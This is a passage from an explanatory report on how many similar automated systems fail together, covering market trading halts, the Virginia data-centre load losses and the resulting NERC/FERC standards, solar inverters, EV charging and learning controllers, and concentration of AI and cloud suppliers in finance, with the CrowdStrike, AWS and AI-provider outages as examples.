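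Halts can also worsen a sell-off, because traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. On the fourth day, the market closed after less than half an hour. Many investors had apparently sold early for fear of being unable to sell later.

Halting some products but not others can also make pricing harder. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to value funds because some of the shares they held were not trading. On Nasdaq, pauses in individual shares helped traders find a new price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. Limits on trading speed may have similar drawbacks. In Meng and Chen's simulation, the limits drove away fast traders whom slower ones could not replace,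 although that result depends on how the simulation represents traders.

Breeden has raised the possibility of AI-specific controls that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question to explore, partly through the Bank's simulations, not as a firm proposal.

The main argument for such controls is that a firm might not use its own off switch when it is needed. In 2010, the fast traders had no reason to think their programs were faulty. If many firms' AI models misread the same false report, each firm might see its own model trading within its limits, and only someone who could see the whole market could recognise the pattern. Powers set up in advance would also save time, since regulators would not have to contact dozens of firms during a crash.

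A control aimed at AI would be much harder to operate than an ordinary trading halt. An exchange can measure a 7 per cent fall automatically, but it can't tell from an order whether an AI model, a simpler program or a person chose it. Regulators could require firms to label their orders, but labels would not cover those that a person places by hand on a model's advice. Someone would also have to decide within seconds whether the models were faulty or were reacting correctly to terrible news. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators took months to establish who had done what.

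Stopping AI traders could also remove the buyers that a falling market needs. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, AI traders corrected prices except when they all read the same false claims. A switch that stopped the traders whether or not they had all read the same false claims would sometimes cause the damage it was meant to prevent, much as the automatic withdrawals did in 2010.

Halts that respond to prices and apply to everyone therefore have a stronger case than a separate switch for AI. Even these halts would not have been triggered in August 2007, because the S&P 500's worst fall that week was less than half the size that now triggers one. A control for that kind of event would have to track the losses or positions that similar funds share, which an exchange cannot work out from an index.

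## What power grid disturbances show

A power grid has to match production to demand continuously, so it can't pause the way an exchange can pause trading until buyers return. Its equipment therefore protects itself within fractions of a second, using settings chosen long before the disturbance. If many firms choose the same settings, their equipment reacts at the same time. Large groups of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid this way in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026.

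Demand for AI is one reason data centres are growing so fast, but in all three events the devices that disconnected data centres from the grid followed fixed rules.

### Three dips in a minute

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects against surges, failed on a 230 kV power line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives a timed account of the next 82 seconds.

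The failure caused a short circuit, and automatic switches cut off the line in 42 milliseconds, as they should. Many short circuits on overhead lines are temporary, for example when a branch brushes a wire and falls clear, so utilities program the switches to reconnect the line after a short wait. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit, and the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal until the switches opened again.

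| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends of the line reconnect | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end reconnects | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end reconnects | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | One end reconnects | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end reconnects | 59 ms |

The voltage was low for only about a third of a second in total, but about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Most of it did not return for hours. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it.

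Data centres cover short interruptions with an uninterruptible power supply. The common type uses batteries, which take over during a voltage dip and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Another type uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and someone usually has to switch the load back by hand. NERC also learned from the owners that many sites count dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until staff reconnect them to the grid. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. It is a reasonable precaution for one building, since batteries last only a short time and repeated dips may mean worse is coming.

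About 1,260 MW, or 84 per cent of the lost demand, disconnected at the third dip. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the counter and the utility's reconnection sequence interacted. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to trip at five would never have tripped. The utility could also have waited longer between reconnection attempts, although customers would then wait longer for power after a temporary fault. Either change could have prevented most of the loss, provided the equipment could tolerate the extra dips, but each side needed to know the other's setting to see the problem.

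The grid coped well. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, and operators brought the voltage down from 7 per cent above normal. NERC was more concerned about a larger loss of demand, because planners had prepared for large power stations failing but not for so much demand disappearing at once.

### Why every site recorded a success

In one building with a counter, every entry in the event log matched the design. At each of the first two voltage dips, the batteries took over and then returned the load to the grid. At the third, the counter reached its limit, the building switched to backup power, and the servers kept running. If the building also monitored the grid's voltage, it would have recorded abnormally high readings after it disconnected, which could easily be mistaken for a further reason to disconnect.

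The log did not record what neighbouring sites did. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centres withdrew from the grid in July 2024. Savalia, a data centre engineer, writes in Power Magazine that sites reacted alike because companies copied reference designs from campus to campus as the industry grew. NERC adds that much of a site's response depends on controls supplied by equipment vendors, so even owners who never compared designs could have sites that behave similarly.

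Engineers who protect ordinary electrical networks avoid this by grading their devices. The fuse nearest a fault blows first, and those further upstream respond more slowly, so one faulty kettle does not black out a street. Savalia points out that data centres in a region have thousands of nearly identical devices and nothing to stagger their responses.

Random variety in the settings would have helped less than one might expect. In July 2024, sites set to disconnect after four disturbances would have dropped off the grid only five seconds after those set to disconnect after three. The grid would have benefited only if some settings had kept sites connected through the entire sequence.

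### The second event and the two waves of 2026

NERC published its review on 8 January 2025. On 17 February, another high-voltage line failed in Virginia and the grid again lost about 1,500 MW of demand, this time from roughly 40 data centres. The owners could not have redesigned much equipment in six weeks, and nobody had ordered them to change anything.

The event of 22 July 2026 began with badly tightened bolts. They let a connection on a 230 kV line overheat, and a conductor pulled free. The local utility, Dominion Energy, described what happened next in preliminary findings that accompany the slides by Wharton:

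1. At 7:56:09 the line short-circuited. The switches disconnected it, tried to reconnect it at once and disconnected it again.
2. Each end of the line made another attempt within about 20 seconds. At 7:56:33, Dominion recorded that 2,970 MW of data centre load had moved to backup power.
3. The voltage rose. Current flowing along a line normally causes the voltage to drop on the way, so when much less power flows, the voltage at the far end climbs.
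4. The high voltage prompted more data centres to leave, and Dominion recorded a further loss of 1,099 MW at 7:57:40.
5. Automatic equipment and operators disconnected capacitors, which raise the voltage, and operators connected reactors, which lower it. The data centres returned within 30 minutes.

The first wave resembles the July 2024 event because a local disturbance reached many similar sites at once. The second wave is more worrying because the sites were reacting to their neighbours disconnecting.

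The timestamps don't quite fit the explanation for the later departures, though it is plausible. According to PJM, demand across its whole grid had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second loss. Some of the records may lag behind events, or some of those data centres may have left the grid earlier than the timeline shows. More precise recordings from the sites could establish how much of the loss was feedback.

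Published totals for the event also differ because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4,069 MW | The two recorded losses added together |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's zone between 7:56 and 7:57 |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across PJM's grid between 7:55:40 and 7:56:45 |
| Roughly 3,000 MW | The estimate from Texas RE, which is close to the first loss alone |

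Adding the two losses gives the gross load that disconnected. The net fall in demand, about 3,800 MW, also reflects sites that had already switched from batteries back to the grid, and ordinary changes in other customers' use. The net figure is therefore better for judging the effect on frequency, while the gross figure gives a better idea of how much equipment reacted.

Dominion's zone lost 22 per cent of its demand within about a minute. The loss could have been larger, because demand from the two clusters of data centres involved has separately peaked at about 4,250 and 2,190 MW.

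### From an incident review to binding standards

Grid measurements alone could not have explained the first event. They showed NERC that demand had vanished while the utility's equipment worked properly, but NERC learned about the counters by talking to the owners. The risk became visible when someone combined the two kinds of information.

NERC then tried to find out whether other regions were prepared. It set up a task force in August 2024 and, in September 2025, sent grid companies an alert that also worked as a survey, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for dealing with such loads. That finding appears in NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a stronger alert issued on 4 May. It asks grid companies to:

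- collect the settings of each data centre's backup and protection equipment, including the voltage and timing at which it would reconnect
- build computer models of the sites, and use them to find faults that could make many leave together
- install fault recorders, or get access to those that the owners already have
- repeat relevant studies when a site grows, changes its settings or takes on a very different use, such as AI training

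Computer models of this kind can show a joint failure before it happens. A planner who knows that 50 sites each disconnect after three disturbances, and that the line feeding them reconnects twice within 20 seconds, can work out the result before an arrester fails.

The alert also recommends testing new sites by raising and lowering their voltage by 10 per cent, where possible. This would help find sites that disconnect from the grid when the voltage is slightly high. It would show little about how sites would respond to a repeat of July 2024, when the voltage fell by at least 60 per cent several times in a row.

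Grid companies had to reply by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking the recommended steps. It had even less influence over data centres, which its standards did not cover. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the July order that set the deadline of 31 December, made NERC's voluntary timetable compulsory. It also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

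NERC has met the deadline. NERC (2026) took comments until 18 September on draft standards covering the data that planners need for their models, communication with operators, the coordination of protection equipment, and the recording of disturbances. The drafts passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. Patel (2026) reported on 2 December that NERC and PJM had submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. NERC's standards will become enforceable once FERC approves them.

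This first set will help planners see the risk but contains no minimum requirement for ride-through. NERC plans to add one in 2027, about three years after the first event. Meanwhile, PJM (2026) has asked FERC to approve rules for its region that would keep data centres connected during disturbances.

The proposed size threshold may exclude some data centres that contribute to the risk. The standards would apply to loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In May, NERC was still considering lower thresholds of 20 MW and 60 kV. The average demand lost per data centre was about 21 MW in July 2024 and 38 MW in February 2025, both below 50 MW. These averages probably exaggerate the gap, because several buildings can count as one site and some may have dropped only part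 of their load. Still, a threshold based on each firm's size is poorly suited to a risk that depends on their combined load.

Texas has moved faster. Its grid operator, ERCOT, had 5,728 MW of large loads in operation in February and had approved connection studies for another 17,181 MW, according to slides from a conference held by NERC (2026). Its ride-through requirements took effect on 1 August. If a site's settings are in doubt, planners assume that it disconnects whenever the voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect. If the owner documents a better response, planners take that into account. Each of the six dips in July 2024 would have been enough to trigger the assumed disconnection, so owners who want a connection have a strong reason to disclose their settings.

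Older sites are harder to deal with. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, decided to apply its full standards only to new data centres, which would exempt up to 30,000 MW of older ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the risk is potentially 20 times that of the 1,500 MW event in Virginia. That comparison assumes that every exempt site could disconnect at once, but a voltage dip is severe only within a limited area. The number of exempt sites in each cluster would be a better measure of the risk.

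### Solar inverters that shared one frequency limit

Grid operators had already faced this problem with solar power. A solar panel needs an inverter to convert its output to alternating current, and the inverter's software controls when it disconnects from the grid. From the mid-2000s, German connection rules required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency, normally 50 Hz in Europe, rose above 50.2 Hz.

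This rule did no harm while there were few solar panels. By 2011, engineers estimated that panels following it could be producing about 9,000 MW on a sunny day, while the continental European grid kept 3,000 MW in reserve for sudden losses. If a surplus of power had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, the grid would have needed a modest cut in production, but all 9,000 MW would have shut off at once and turned the surplus into a severe shortage. The frequency had already passed that level in November 2006, when the grid split apart and the frequency in part of Europe rose to about 51.4 Hz.

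Germany ordered owners to modify roughly 300,000 installations from 2012. The replacement rule required new inverters to reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, by 40 per cent for each further hertz. At 50.7 Hz, an inverter that had been producing 10 kW would produce 8 kW. All the inverters still reacted alike, but their combined response now pushed the frequency back towards normal.

Engineers found this danger by calculation rather than through an accident, because the rule was public and they knew the number of panels. But the rule itself had made the inverters behave alike. A minimum standard for data centres could have a similar effect if every owner programs its equipment to disconnect from the grid at exactly the point where the standard allows it.

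American experience with solar inverters suggests that correcting a problem can take years. In August 2016, short circuits during a California wildfire led to the loss of almost 1,200 MW of solar power. Many inverters had misread a distorted voltage wave as a large drop in frequency, although the true frequency had barely changed. PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for inverters in 2019. FERC did not approve a mandatory national standard until 2025, and NERC is already revising it. Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, describe a draft exception for certain converters that can absorb only a limited amount of energy when voltage dips recur within ten seconds. Some data centres will probably need similar exceptions, and each exception leaves planners with a known amount of equipment that may still disconnect.

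### Half a million chargers and one price

Electric car chargers and home batteries can act at the same time even when there is no fault on the grid. Many suppliers sell cheaper electricity at night, and owners program their chargers to start when the cheap rate does. Every owner saves money, but the chargers all start at the same time instead of at times that vary with people's habits.

Suppose 500,000 cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kW. If their owners start charging when they get home, at times spread evenly between 5 and 10 p.m., at most 200,000 cars charge at once, drawing 1,400 MW. If all the owners wait for a cheap rate that starts at midnight, demand jumps by 3,500 MW within seconds. Britain's grid operator plans for the sudden loss of up to about 1,800 MW of generation, which has the same effect on frequency as an equal jump in demand.

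| When the cars start charging | Highest demand | Fastest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 5 and 10 p.m. | 1,400 MW | 12 MW a minute |
| All at midnight | 3,500 MW | 3,500 MW within seconds |
| Midnight plus a random delay of up to 10 minutes | 3,500 MW | 350 MW a minute |
| Midnight plus a random delay of up to 30 minutes | 3,500 MW | 117 MW a minute |
| Evenly between midnight and 4 a.m. | 1,750 MW | 15 MW a minute |

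Random delays spread out the chargers' start times without coordination, because each charger generates its own delay. Halfway through the delay period, the number that have started will typically differ from half by only about √(500,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 354 chargers, or 2.5 MW. Demand therefore rises smoothly, and power stations can follow a smooth rise much more easily than a sudden jump.

The delay slows the rise in demand but doesn't lower the peak. Twenty such cars on one street will still draw 140 kW ten minutes after midnight, which may be too much for the street's transformer. Midnight charging can be better for the country as a whole because other demand is low then, but the starts may have to be spread over hours to avoid overloading local cables.

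Since 2022, British rules have required new home chargers to apply a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. The charger must allow this limit to be raised to as much as 30 minutes, and the owner can cancel a delay. A random delay of several minutes would make a battery useless for helping to stop a fall in frequency, because the battery has to respond within about a second.

Home batteries can cause larger swings than chargers of similar power because they can supply power as well as draw it. A battery that switches from charging at 5 kW to supplying 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW. Only 350,000 of them, reacting to one price spike, would produce the same 3,500 MW change as the chargers.

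Measurements confirm that prices synchronise charging. Idaho National Laboratory analysed an American project from the early 2010s in which home charging in San Diego jumped at midnight, when the cheapest rate began, though there were far too few cars to disturb the grid. Across continental Europe, grid frequency regularly shifts around the hour because power stations change their output to follow hourly trading schedules. On 10 January 2019, such a shift coincided with a faulty measurement on lines between Germany and Austria, and the frequency fell to about 49.8 Hz. These records show that a shared schedule can shift the frequency of a very large grid, although the 3,500 MW figure for chargers is still only a calculation.

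### What happens when the devices learn

Battery controllers that learn from prices can create a cycle. Suppose electricity is equally cheap at 1 a.m. and 2 a.m., and every battery charges at 1 a.m. on Monday. The extra demand makes that hour expensive. If each controller then chooses whichever hour was cheaper the night before, they all move to 2 a.m. on Tuesday and back to 1 a.m. on Wednesday. Each controller uses accurate prices from the previous night, but the hour it chooses becomes the expensive one because all the others choose it too.

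Learning more slowly can be enough to fix the problem. If only a tenth of the batteries in the busier hour move each night, the share charging at 1 a.m. falls from 100 per cent to 90, then 81, and reaches about 53 per cent after six nights.

Ramchurn and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2011, in a simulation based on the average consumption of 26 million British homes. They warned that software agents that each optimise one home could create new peaks in demand by making consumption too uniform. When the agents instead adapted gradually to grid prices, they reduced peak household demand by up to 17 per cent. The agents did not have to share their plans, because the price gave them enough information to shift their consumption to different times.

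This is encouraging evidence for learning controllers, but it comes from a simulation in which all the agents followed a method designed for that purpose. A company that sells charging software competes by lowering its customers' bills. If its controller reacts faster than the others, it can schedule charging in the cheap hour before the price rises, so it may take a rule to keep controllers learning slowly.

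### What AI does on grids today

Forecasting is the oldest and most established use of AI on the grid. By the late 1990s, more than 30 utilities in the United States and Canada used one neural network program to predict demand, and operators now also use machine learning to predict wind and solar output. People and software use these forecasts to schedule power stations. A shared error can leave the whole system short of power, as in the earlier example of twenty suppliers, but operators usually have minutes or hours to correct it.

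AI also advises control-room staff, for example by flagging unusual readings or suggesting how to relieve an overloaded line. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which learning programs manage a simulated network. On real grids, a person normally approves the AI's suggestions, which slows down mistakes. This offers less protection if operators in neighbouring regions receive and trust the same bad advice.

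Direct control is more common at the edges of the grid, where software schedules batteries and car chargers or bids a battery's output into the market. Many of these systems combine a learned forecast with conventional optimisation, so outsiders can find it hard to tell how much of a decision comes from AI. The fast-acting protection that disconnected the data centres still relies mainly on fixed settings.

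The Virginia events therefore apply only partly to AI control. Copies of the same controller would probably react alike, as data centres built to the same design did. A test at a single site would still not show how neighbouring sites react. And if the controllers respond to voltage, frequency or price, one group's response can trigger the next group's.

NERC's method of investigation applies less well to learned controllers. A planner can read "three dips in one minute" in a settings file and calculate what fifty sites will do, but a learned controller has no such setting. Its response may depend on the weather, recent prices and the charge left in a battery, and an update can change it overnight at every site. A regulator would need to test the controllers on recorded disturbances. NERC's request to repeat studies after a change of settings would also have to cover retraining, which can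 happen much more often than a change of electrical equipment.

### Whether AI coordination could prevent such events

AI could also make these events rarer. Software that knows when each driver needs the car can spread charging across the night far better than a timer can. In the table above, spreading the starts over four hours halves the peak. Planners could also use AI to search thousands of combinations of faults and settings for those that would make many sites disconnect at once. AI would have been much less useful during the Virginia events themselves, because equipment reacted in milliseconds and the main remedy for the 2024 loss was to change the setting of a counter.

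Coordination also creates a risk that separately controlled chargers don't have. If one company schedules all 500,000 chargers, a faulty update or an attacker could switch on 3,500 MW of demand at once. Britain's Energy Act 2023 allows the government to license the remote control of electrical loads, and the government has planned for Ofgem to license firms that control devices in homes and small businesses. A licence would give Ofgem authority over firms whose devices are individually tiny but together can affect the grid as much as a power station.

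Even if each firm is licensed, their charging schedules can still combine to cause a large jump in demand. Suppose five firms each control 100,000 of the chargers. If each spreads its own cars evenly over four hours, the total is also spread evenly, without the firms exchanging any data. But a firm that puts all its cars in the cheapest two hours saves its customers money and adds only 700 MW to the initial jump. If all five do this, the jump is 3,500 MW again.

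A limit on how fast each firm may increase its total load would remove that temptation. With a limit of 3 MW a minute, the five firms together could not add more than 15 MW a minute, whatever their software had learned. Since each car finishes charging after two hours, the firms' combined demand could not exceed about 1,800 MW. The limit would have to work separately from the AI model, so that a faulty model could not override it. It would also need an exception for batteries that respond to emergencies. The regulator would have to lower the limit as more firms entered the market, because ten firms with the same allowance could add 30 MW a minute.

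## What surveys and outages show about shared suppliers

The data centres in Virginia reacted alike partly because their owners had copied designs and bought similar equipment. Firms that use AI can become alike by renting the same models and computers. Regulators can find shared suppliers by asking firms who their suppliers are and by seeing which firms get into trouble when a supplier fails.

### Surveys of AI in finance

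The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, run a voluntary survey every two years. They published the fourth, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, covers the rest of the world too. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a paper the European Central Bank published in November, which draws on existing surveys.

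| Publisher | Date | Who answered | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 26 October 2026 | 196 British firms, of which 105 gave full responses | Whether a firm uses AI, in which systems, with how much autonomy and from which suppliers |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | April 2026 | 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators | How far an organisation has got with each type of AI, and which models and clouds it uses |
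| European Central Bank | 18 November 2026 | Respondents to other bodies' surveys | Varies. Eurostat, for example, asks whether a business uses at least one AI technology |

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86 per cent of respondents in Britain used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022. Some of the rise may reflect who answered. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024. Firms with an AI programme also have more reason than other firms to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about AI.

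Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the reported AI systems, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Among the systems firms rated most important, the share rose from 35 to 53 per cent in two years (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). But ten respondents accounted for 43 per cent of all systems and 62 per cent of the most important ones, so the figures mainly reflect what a few large institutions buy. If fifty small lenders each rented one system from the same vendor, the percentages would barely change.

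In the Cambridge survey, 76 per cent of the financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent from Google and 35 per cent from Anthropic. The first two figures add up to 133 per cent, so at least 33 per cent of the firms used both companies. But a bank that uses one company's model to answer customers and the other's to write software may still have no backup for either job. The sample is spread thinly, with 352 firms in a survey of 151 jurisdictions.

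The European Central Bank's paper adds that institutions using AI for different tasks can still share a risk if those tasks depend on the same provider. It also warns that existing surveys are hard to compare because they define AI differently and put different questions to different populations. The paper cites a Eurostat survey, which leaves out banks, showing that about 20 per cent of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

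Nobody appears to publish comparable figures on AI suppliers in energy. Eurostat's survey includes electricity and gas companies, but it counts how many businesses use AI, not which AI suppliers they share. The earlier example of twenty electricity suppliers using one forecasting model is therefore still hypothetical, and public data can't show how many actually share one.

### Why 52 per cent and 2 per cent can both be right

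Estimates of how many firms use AI agents vary widely. In June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said the Cambridge survey showed that 52 per cent of finance firms already use agentic AI (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). More than half of those firms were still running pilots.

| What the firms reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Cambridge: adopting agentic AI, including pilots | 52% |
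| Cambridge: adopting it beyond the pilot stage | 23% |
| Bank of England and FCA: AI agents deployed | 80% |
| Bank of England and FCA: agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Survey cited by the European Central Bank: asset managers that give AI full or partial authority over investment recommendations or trades | 5% |

Most of the British agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. The low figures better indicate whether agents could start a wave of selling by themselves. The high figures are more relevant to outages, because an employee who relies on an assistant loses it when the provider fails, even if the assistant has no authority to act.

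### How to measure concentration

A common measure of concentration is the combined share of the three largest suppliers. In the British survey, the top three cloud and computing providers had 79 per cent of the supplier relationships that firms reported, up from 73 per cent in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The top three providers of model APIs, which let a firm's software send requests to a model, had 54 per cent. The closest 2024 figure, which covers model providers in general, is 44 per cent.

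These percentages don't show how many firms a supplier's failure would disrupt. Suppose 100 firms each use the same three large clouds and one small one, and can move their work freely between them. The large clouds have 75 per cent of the relationships, yet no firm depends on any one of them. If instead each firm uses a single cloud, and each of the three large ones has 25 customers, their share is still 75 per cent, but 25 firms stop working whenever one of the three fails.

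Economists also use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. Five equal suppliers give an index of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Dividing 1 by the index converts it into a number of equal suppliers, in this case five. The result depends heavily on which suppliers the regulator counts.

Suppose five vendors, A to E, sell AI tools that screen payments for fraud. Ten banks each buy from two vendors, and no two banks choose the same pair. Vendors A, B and C build their tools on one company's model, and D and E build theirs on another company's. Both models run in the same cloud.

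| What the regulator counts | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Banks that lose at least one tool if the largest fails | Banks that lose both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Models | 1.9 | 9 | 3 |
| Clouds | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Every bank can truthfully tell its board that it has two suppliers. If the cloud fails, all ten banks lose both.

How much a bank benefits from a second supplier depends on what the two suppliers have in common and how the bank uses them. Suppose each supplier's tool is unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the year, or almost nine hours.

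| Arrangement | Time without fraud screening in a year |
|---|---|
| Either tool can do the whole job, and they fail independently | 32 seconds |
| Either tool can do the whole job, but half of each one's downtime comes from the shared cloud | 4.4 hours |
| The job needs both tools, and they fail independently | 17.5 hours |

A list with the same two names could match any of the three rows. In the second row, every bank in the example also loses its screening during the same 4.4 hours, when fraud would be easier to commit.

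### What a firm's own supplier list leaves out

A firm's supplier list normally starts with its contracts, but a bank in the example has no contract with the model companies or the cloud provider. Canadian regulators discussed such indirect suppliers, or "nth parties", at an October 2025 workshop summarised in *FIFAI II* by OSFI, which supervises Canadian banks. Participants noted that most AI and cloud providers operate outside financial regulation, which makes it harder to see how likely a failure is or how far it would spread. In Britain, Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map the AI models they use through suppliers as well as their own.

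Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. In the British survey, 77 per cent reported deep technical understanding of their own systems, compared with 24 per cent for third-party systems. For the most important systems they bought, 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation after a failure, but it does not keep the service running.

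The list can also go out of date without the bank changing anything. A vendor may switch to a different model, or the model company may replace one version with another. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium told the Bank of England in February that firms may have little control over such changes, often get short notice of them, and could face correlated risk as a result. Even without an outage, several banks may start blocking a certain kind of payment on the same morning because a new version of a model they all use treats it as suspicious.

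A bank could in principle map all its own dependencies by asking its vendors about every layer. It would then know that it relies on one cloud provider, but not that nine other banks rely on the same one, unless someone combined the banks' maps.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An outage is a natural experiment because it affects some people and not others without a researcher arranging it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages this way in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* and found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with fresh news. The result suggests that enough investors were already using one provider for its outages to show up in market data, which no one could have seen from a single firm's records.

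The largest recent outage, which did not involve AI, began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file describing new threats. The file required CrowdStrike's program on each computer to check a twenty-first value, but the program had only twenty. The program tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

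CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to large organisations such as banks, airlines and hospitals. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each computer. It took six days to get about 97 per cent of them back online.

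Some customers tried to protect themselves by using a CrowdStrike setting that kept them one or two versions behind the latest release, so that other customers would run into any faults first. But that setting covered only the program itself. CrowdStrike sent the threat files to everyone at once, because customers want immediate protection from new threats. A backup computer did not help if it ran the same software and had received the same file.

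### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in northern Virginia disrupted banks, payment apps, games and government websites in several countries. Amazon attributed the fault to the automation that maintained the network addresses of a widely used database. One program wrote new lists of addresses, and a second program put them into use. Amazon ran several copies of the second program so that the work would continue if one failed.

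1. One copy was unusually slow in applying an old list.
2. Another copy applied the newest list and began to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy finished and replaced the newest list with its old one.
4. The other copy then deleted that list because it was out of date, which left the database with no addresses.

Other systems could no longer find the database, and the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen hours, partly because the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all at once, and engineers had to limit incoming work so it could catch up. These were conventional programs, each doing roughly what its designers intended, and the extra copies meant to make the service more reliable contributed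 to the failure.

Many customers had spread their systems over several data centres in Virginia, which protects against a fire or power cut in one building, but the missing addresses affected the whole region. Distance did not fully protect customers either, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, including changes to who can access an account, depended on Virginia. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts, although Amazon also has data centres in London.

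If AI tools had been running on the affected systems, the firms' fallbacks could have caused a further problem. Suppose the twenty electricity suppliers have forecasting models with different strengths, all hosted in one region. When that region fails, each supplier uses last week's demand as its forecast. This is sensible for one firm, but when all twenty do it, their forecasts share the same error.

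### When AI providers fail

Outages at AI companies have become fairly frequent. *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Thoughtworks on the 2 June disruption of Anthropic's models, mentions several earlier outages that year. The table shows two later outages and a cut-off with a legal cause.

| Event in 2026 | What stopped working | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
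| June, a provider of two advanced models | Both models, throughout Europe | Weeks for one model, and continued restrictions on the other | A US export-control directive |
| 25 July, OpenAI | ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex, worldwide | Two to three hours | Unknown on the day |
| 23 November, Anthropic | Requests to at least five Claude models, with elevated error rates | 1 hour 18 minutes | Identified by Anthropic within eight minutes, but not described in its updates |

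International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* reports that the July outage was OpenAI's fourth in four days and also affected the many outside applications that use its API. A Slovenian news report, *Globalni izpad ChatGPT-ja*, puts the recovery shortly after 1 p.m. Central European time, about two hours after the outage began. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists models from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. A firm that used one Anthropic model as a fallback for another could therefore have had errors from both.

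These outages ended much sooner than CrowdStrike's because the fault was on the provider's side. Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after its first notice, and the fix reached every customer without anyone having to visit a computer. Central control makes a shared service quicker to repair, but it also lets one decision withdraw the service from everybody. The export-control case lasted longest, although nothing was broken. A European bank with two American providers would have been safe only because the directive covered one company's models, and a broader directive could have removed both.

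The accounts of these outages do not identify a bank that had to stop lending or making payments. They are good evidence that many customers can lose access to a model at the same time, but they provide little evidence of how much harm that does. The damage may have been limited because most AI agents in British finance only support staff. The harm could grow as firms hand over more work to AI and fewer employees remember how to do it by hand.

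The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA's October guidance calls for firms to have fallback options and understand any reliance on a single model. Yet many firms in the British survey described their cloud providers as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested their plans for leaving one. A useful test of switching AI models has to check the quality of the answers as well as the connection. Instructions written for one model may work poorly with another, so a lender that switches in an emergency might change which applicants it approves. Models from different providers also often make the same mistakes, so switching may not correct them.

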